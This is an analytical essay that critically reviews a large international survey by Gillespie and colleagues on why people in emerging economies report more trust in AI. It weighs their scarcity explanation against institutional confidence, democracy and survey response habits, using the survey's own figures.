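Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. AI can help where services, skills or information are scarce. Their main example is healthcare, where AI could improve both the service and people's health in places with few medical professionals. It could also help workers and firms overcome a lack of language skills or contacts and reach customers abroad. They add that new technologies play a growing part in these countries' economic development.

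The authors write only that the pattern "may be due to" these advantages, though Gillespie called them the likely reason in the University of Melbourne's press release. To support this explanation, they cite a survey by Ipsos and Google in which people in emerging economies, especially Nigerians, were more likely to expect AI to help the economy. The survey is evidence of that expectation, but it doesn't show that the expectation leads people to trust AI.

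### Do people with less trust AI more?

The survey's income figures do not fit a simple version of this explanation. Among people who place their household in a high income group, 90% expect benefits from AI, compared with 83% in a middle group and 74% in a low one. In the same groups, 80%, 72% and 60% respectively say they have experienced benefits. The people with the most gaps for AI to fill are therefore the least likely to expect or report benefits. These figures pool all 47 countries, so poorer people in emerging economies could still be an exception.

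The country results also fit the authors' explanation poorly. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are wealthy, yet they are among the six emerging economies where trust is especially high. Most respondents in India and Nigeria are graduates, who are probably less likely than others there to lack access to a doctor. Among people in emerging economies who were assigned healthcare AI, only 28% had any experience of it (13% in advanced economies), so most of the gains in the authors' main example are still to come.

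A more modest version of the explanation could still be true. An educated Nigerian may have a good doctor and still see how much AI could do for a country with too few doctors. To test this, researchers would need to ask people separately about their own needs and their hopes for their country.

### Four paths to trust

The authors also explain part of the gap with a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly several attitudes predict one another. The model uses answers from 46,524 people and has four main predictors of trust. "Trust" here combines willingness to trust AI with the belief that AI is trustworthy.

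Each predictor has a standardized coefficient, which measures its link with trust in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers spread around the average. If two groups are alike on the other predictors but one views institutions more favourably by one standard deviation, a coefficient of .62 means that this group will, on average, score .62 of a standard deviation higher on trust.

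| Predictor of trust | Coefficient | Survey measure | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | .62 | Say laws and safeguards are adequate | 55% | 37% |
| | | Have confidence in big technology companies | 84% | 64% |
| Expected benefits | .23 | Expect benefits from AI | 90% | 79% |
| AI literacy | .11 | Have had AI training or education | 50% | 32% |
| Concern about risks | −.08 | Are concerned about harms | 78% | 79% |

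The institutional path is by far the strongest. It combines the belief that current rules make AI safe with confidence that various organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest. The two groups of countries differ most in their confidence in companies, by 20 points for big technology firms and 15 for commercial organisations such as banks and retailers. The difference is seven points for governments and only two or three for universities and healthcare institutions.

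Expected benefits have the second-largest coefficient, just over a third the size of the largest. This is the path that fits the authors' argument about scarcity and development.

The literacy path is weaker, and most of its measures are self-assessments. In emerging economies, 74% of people say they can use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced ones. The team also tested knowledge by asking whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. The gap there was only nine points (70% and 61%), so some of the difference in self-rated ability may reflect confidence. Countries with more AI training also don't reliably have higher trust. In Lithuania, 50% of people have had some AI training and average trust is 3.7 out of 7, while in Hungary the figures are 19% and 4.1.

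Of the four factors, concern about risks has the weakest link with trust, and it is almost equal in the two groups, so it cannot explain the gap. Yet the authors write that the other three factors "help to reduce concerns about risks" in emerging economies. If so, concern should be lower there, unless it would have been higher without those factors, and the authors offer no evidence that it would have been. They also report that concern is much the same among people with and without AI training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that literacy reduces it.

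Together, the predictors explain 79% of the variance between individuals in trust and 72% in acceptance. Trust itself predicts acceptance with a coefficient of .43. Once the model controls for these attitudes, living in an emerging economy adds no more than .03 to acceptance. This is the model's best evidence for the authors' explanation, because it suggests that the measured attitudes explain most of the acceptance gap. The authors give no equivalent figure for trust.

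### From individuals to countries

A model can predict individual trust well without explaining why two groups of countries differ. The authors pooled everyone in one analysis and did not calculate how much of the trust gap comes from each path. Pooling also risks circularity. If some third factor makes Nigerians both more trusting of AI and happier with its regulation, that pattern will raise the coefficient that is supposed to explain their trust.

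The published country averages allow a rougher check. The table below again separates the six emerging economies with the strongest pattern from the other countries.

| Average | Six emerging economies | Other 11 | 30 advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Laws and safeguards are adequate (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Expected benefits (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Have had AI training | 65% | 42% | 32% |

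Expected benefits differ between emerging and advanced economies but barely differ between the six countries and the other eleven. They could help explain why Mexicans trust AI more than Canadians do, but they explain much less about why Nigerians trust it so much more than Mexicans do. Views of regulation follow trust almost exactly. The country figures therefore support the institutional path better than the argument about scarcity and development that Gillespie made in the press release.

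However, views of regulation may predict trust so strongly partly because the two measures overlap. The team measured the adequacy of regulation with four statements. One was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and someone who is comfortable with AI is already close to trusting it. Another was that current law helps to ensure AI is safe, while one of the items on trustworthiness is whether AI is "safe and secure to use".

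Respondents were also probably not judging the rules themselves, since 83% did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. India, Australia and Canada were still debating AI legislation at the time of the survey, yet 73% of Indians considered current safeguards adequate, compared with 30% of Australians and 27% of Canadians. People covered by the European Union's AI Act rated their regulation no differently from people in other advanced economies, though the Act's first obligations took effect only after the survey. The answers probably reflect people's general confidence that someone is keeping AI under control.

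The model does poorly at explaining changes over time. Across the 17 countries with data from both 2022 and 2024, the average rating of safeguards stayed at 4.0 and self-reported knowledge of AI stayed at 2.6. Expected benefits also held steady in most countries, yet willingness to rely on AI fell. Germany fits the model because both its rating of safeguards and its willingness to rely on AI fell. But in South Korea the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 while willingness to rely on AI did not change, and in Japan the rating rose slightly while willingness fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Confidence in companies may have changed in ways these figures don't show.

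The authors acknowledge that they surveyed each person only once and that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred". They still call the predictors "drivers" and describe their "influence" on trust. Trust could instead affect these predictors, since a person who already trusts AI has less reason to find the law inadequate.

### Rival explanations

Political systems could account for some of the gap. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the same survey's country averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. People in less democratic countries trusted and accepted AI more. Adjusting for the democracy score cut the emerging economies' lead in trust from 0.64 of a point to 0.35, a 45% reduction, slightly more than the 35–40% given in their text. When they also adjusted for age, sex, education, national income and AI literacy,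 the lead fell to 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

At that stage the democracy score no longer clearly predicted trust either, although it still predicted acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. Forty-seven countries are too few to separate so many overlapping influences precisely. Adjusting for AI literacy is also debatable, because people who trust AI may use it more and so learn more about it.

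Kiss and Rosa-García suggest several reasons for the link. People used to unexplained official decisions may demand fewer explanations from AI, and people who defer to authority may extend that deference to machines. People may also defend the institutions they live under. These explanations would fit the strong institutional path in the Melbourne model, but the researchers did not measure any of them. They also cite Pham and colleagues' study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, which gives mixed support. People in the less democratic countries trusted government bodies more and had a more positive attitude to AI, but they did not trust AI solutions specifically any more than others did.

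Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government or powerful companies. This could inflate answers about regulation more than answers about relying on a chatbot, and so exaggerate the importance of institutions. But such reluctance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because India and Nigeria, the two most trusting countries, hold competitive elections, and the link between democracy and trust remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt.

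The data give little support to another possible explanation, that people who trust institutions in general also trust AI. If that explained the gap, emerging economies would show more confidence in every kind of institution by roughly similar amounts, but the difference is much larger for technology companies. The share of people with high confidence in big technology companies is 55% in emerging economies and 30% in advanced ones, compared with 58% and 50% for universities and 47% and 41% for healthcare institutions. Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI*, a separate poll in five countries, also links low trust in Germany, Britain and the United States to weak confidence in the institutions behind the technology. Edelman is a communications firm that advises companies on their reputations, so this conclusion suits its business.

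National differences in how people answer surveys are harder to rule out. The authors describe no adjustment for them, and some answers about regulation may reflect them. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, majorities agreed that AI regulation is needed, that current regulation is adequate and that there is too much of it. A tendency to agree with every statement would produce this pattern, though a person can also consistently believe all three. In India, however, only 48% agreed that regulation is needed, the lowest share of any country, which counts against this explanation.

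Correcting for such habits would narrow the trust gap, but it would also create a gap in concern about harms, where the two groups' scores are equal. If people in emerging economies give answers that are too high by 5% of the length of any scale, the correction would cut their lead in trust from 0.64 to 0.34 of a point and make them 0.2 of a point less concerned than people in advanced economies. For the habit to explain the entire trust gap, their true level of concern would have to be about 3.0 out of 5, lower than the reported average in any of the 47 countries.

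### Caution and optimism

Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit. They suggest it may be "appropriate rational caution", given how people see the use of AI, how far regulation has developed and how little many people know about the technology. This warning is useful, especially given KPMG's commercial interest, because more trust is better only if the systems are trustworthy.

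The survey did not measure how well those systems work, so it cannot show whether the caution is appropriate. Low AI literacy is also an odd reason to call the caution rational. People who know little about a technology may be wise to hold back, but if their level of trust turned out to be right, that would be partly luck. And if incomplete regulation justifies caution in Australia, it should justify some in India too. The authors note evidence that organisations, including those in emerging economies, are still at an early stage of putting responsible AI measures into practice, so people in those economies may have more confidence in the safeguards than is warranted.

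The authors also argue that high trust in emerging economies is not "blind optimism", since greater benefits offset the harms people experience there. Their data give this some support. Among those assigned generative AI, 60% in emerging economies had experience of it, compared with 45% in advanced ones, and users in emerging economies were slightly more likely to report harms. Many of them have evidently seen AI go wrong and still trust it. Their trust is therefore informed to a degree, but people can know about a risk and still do little to guard against it. The authors accept this, and warn that high trust can lead to overconfidence and complacency.
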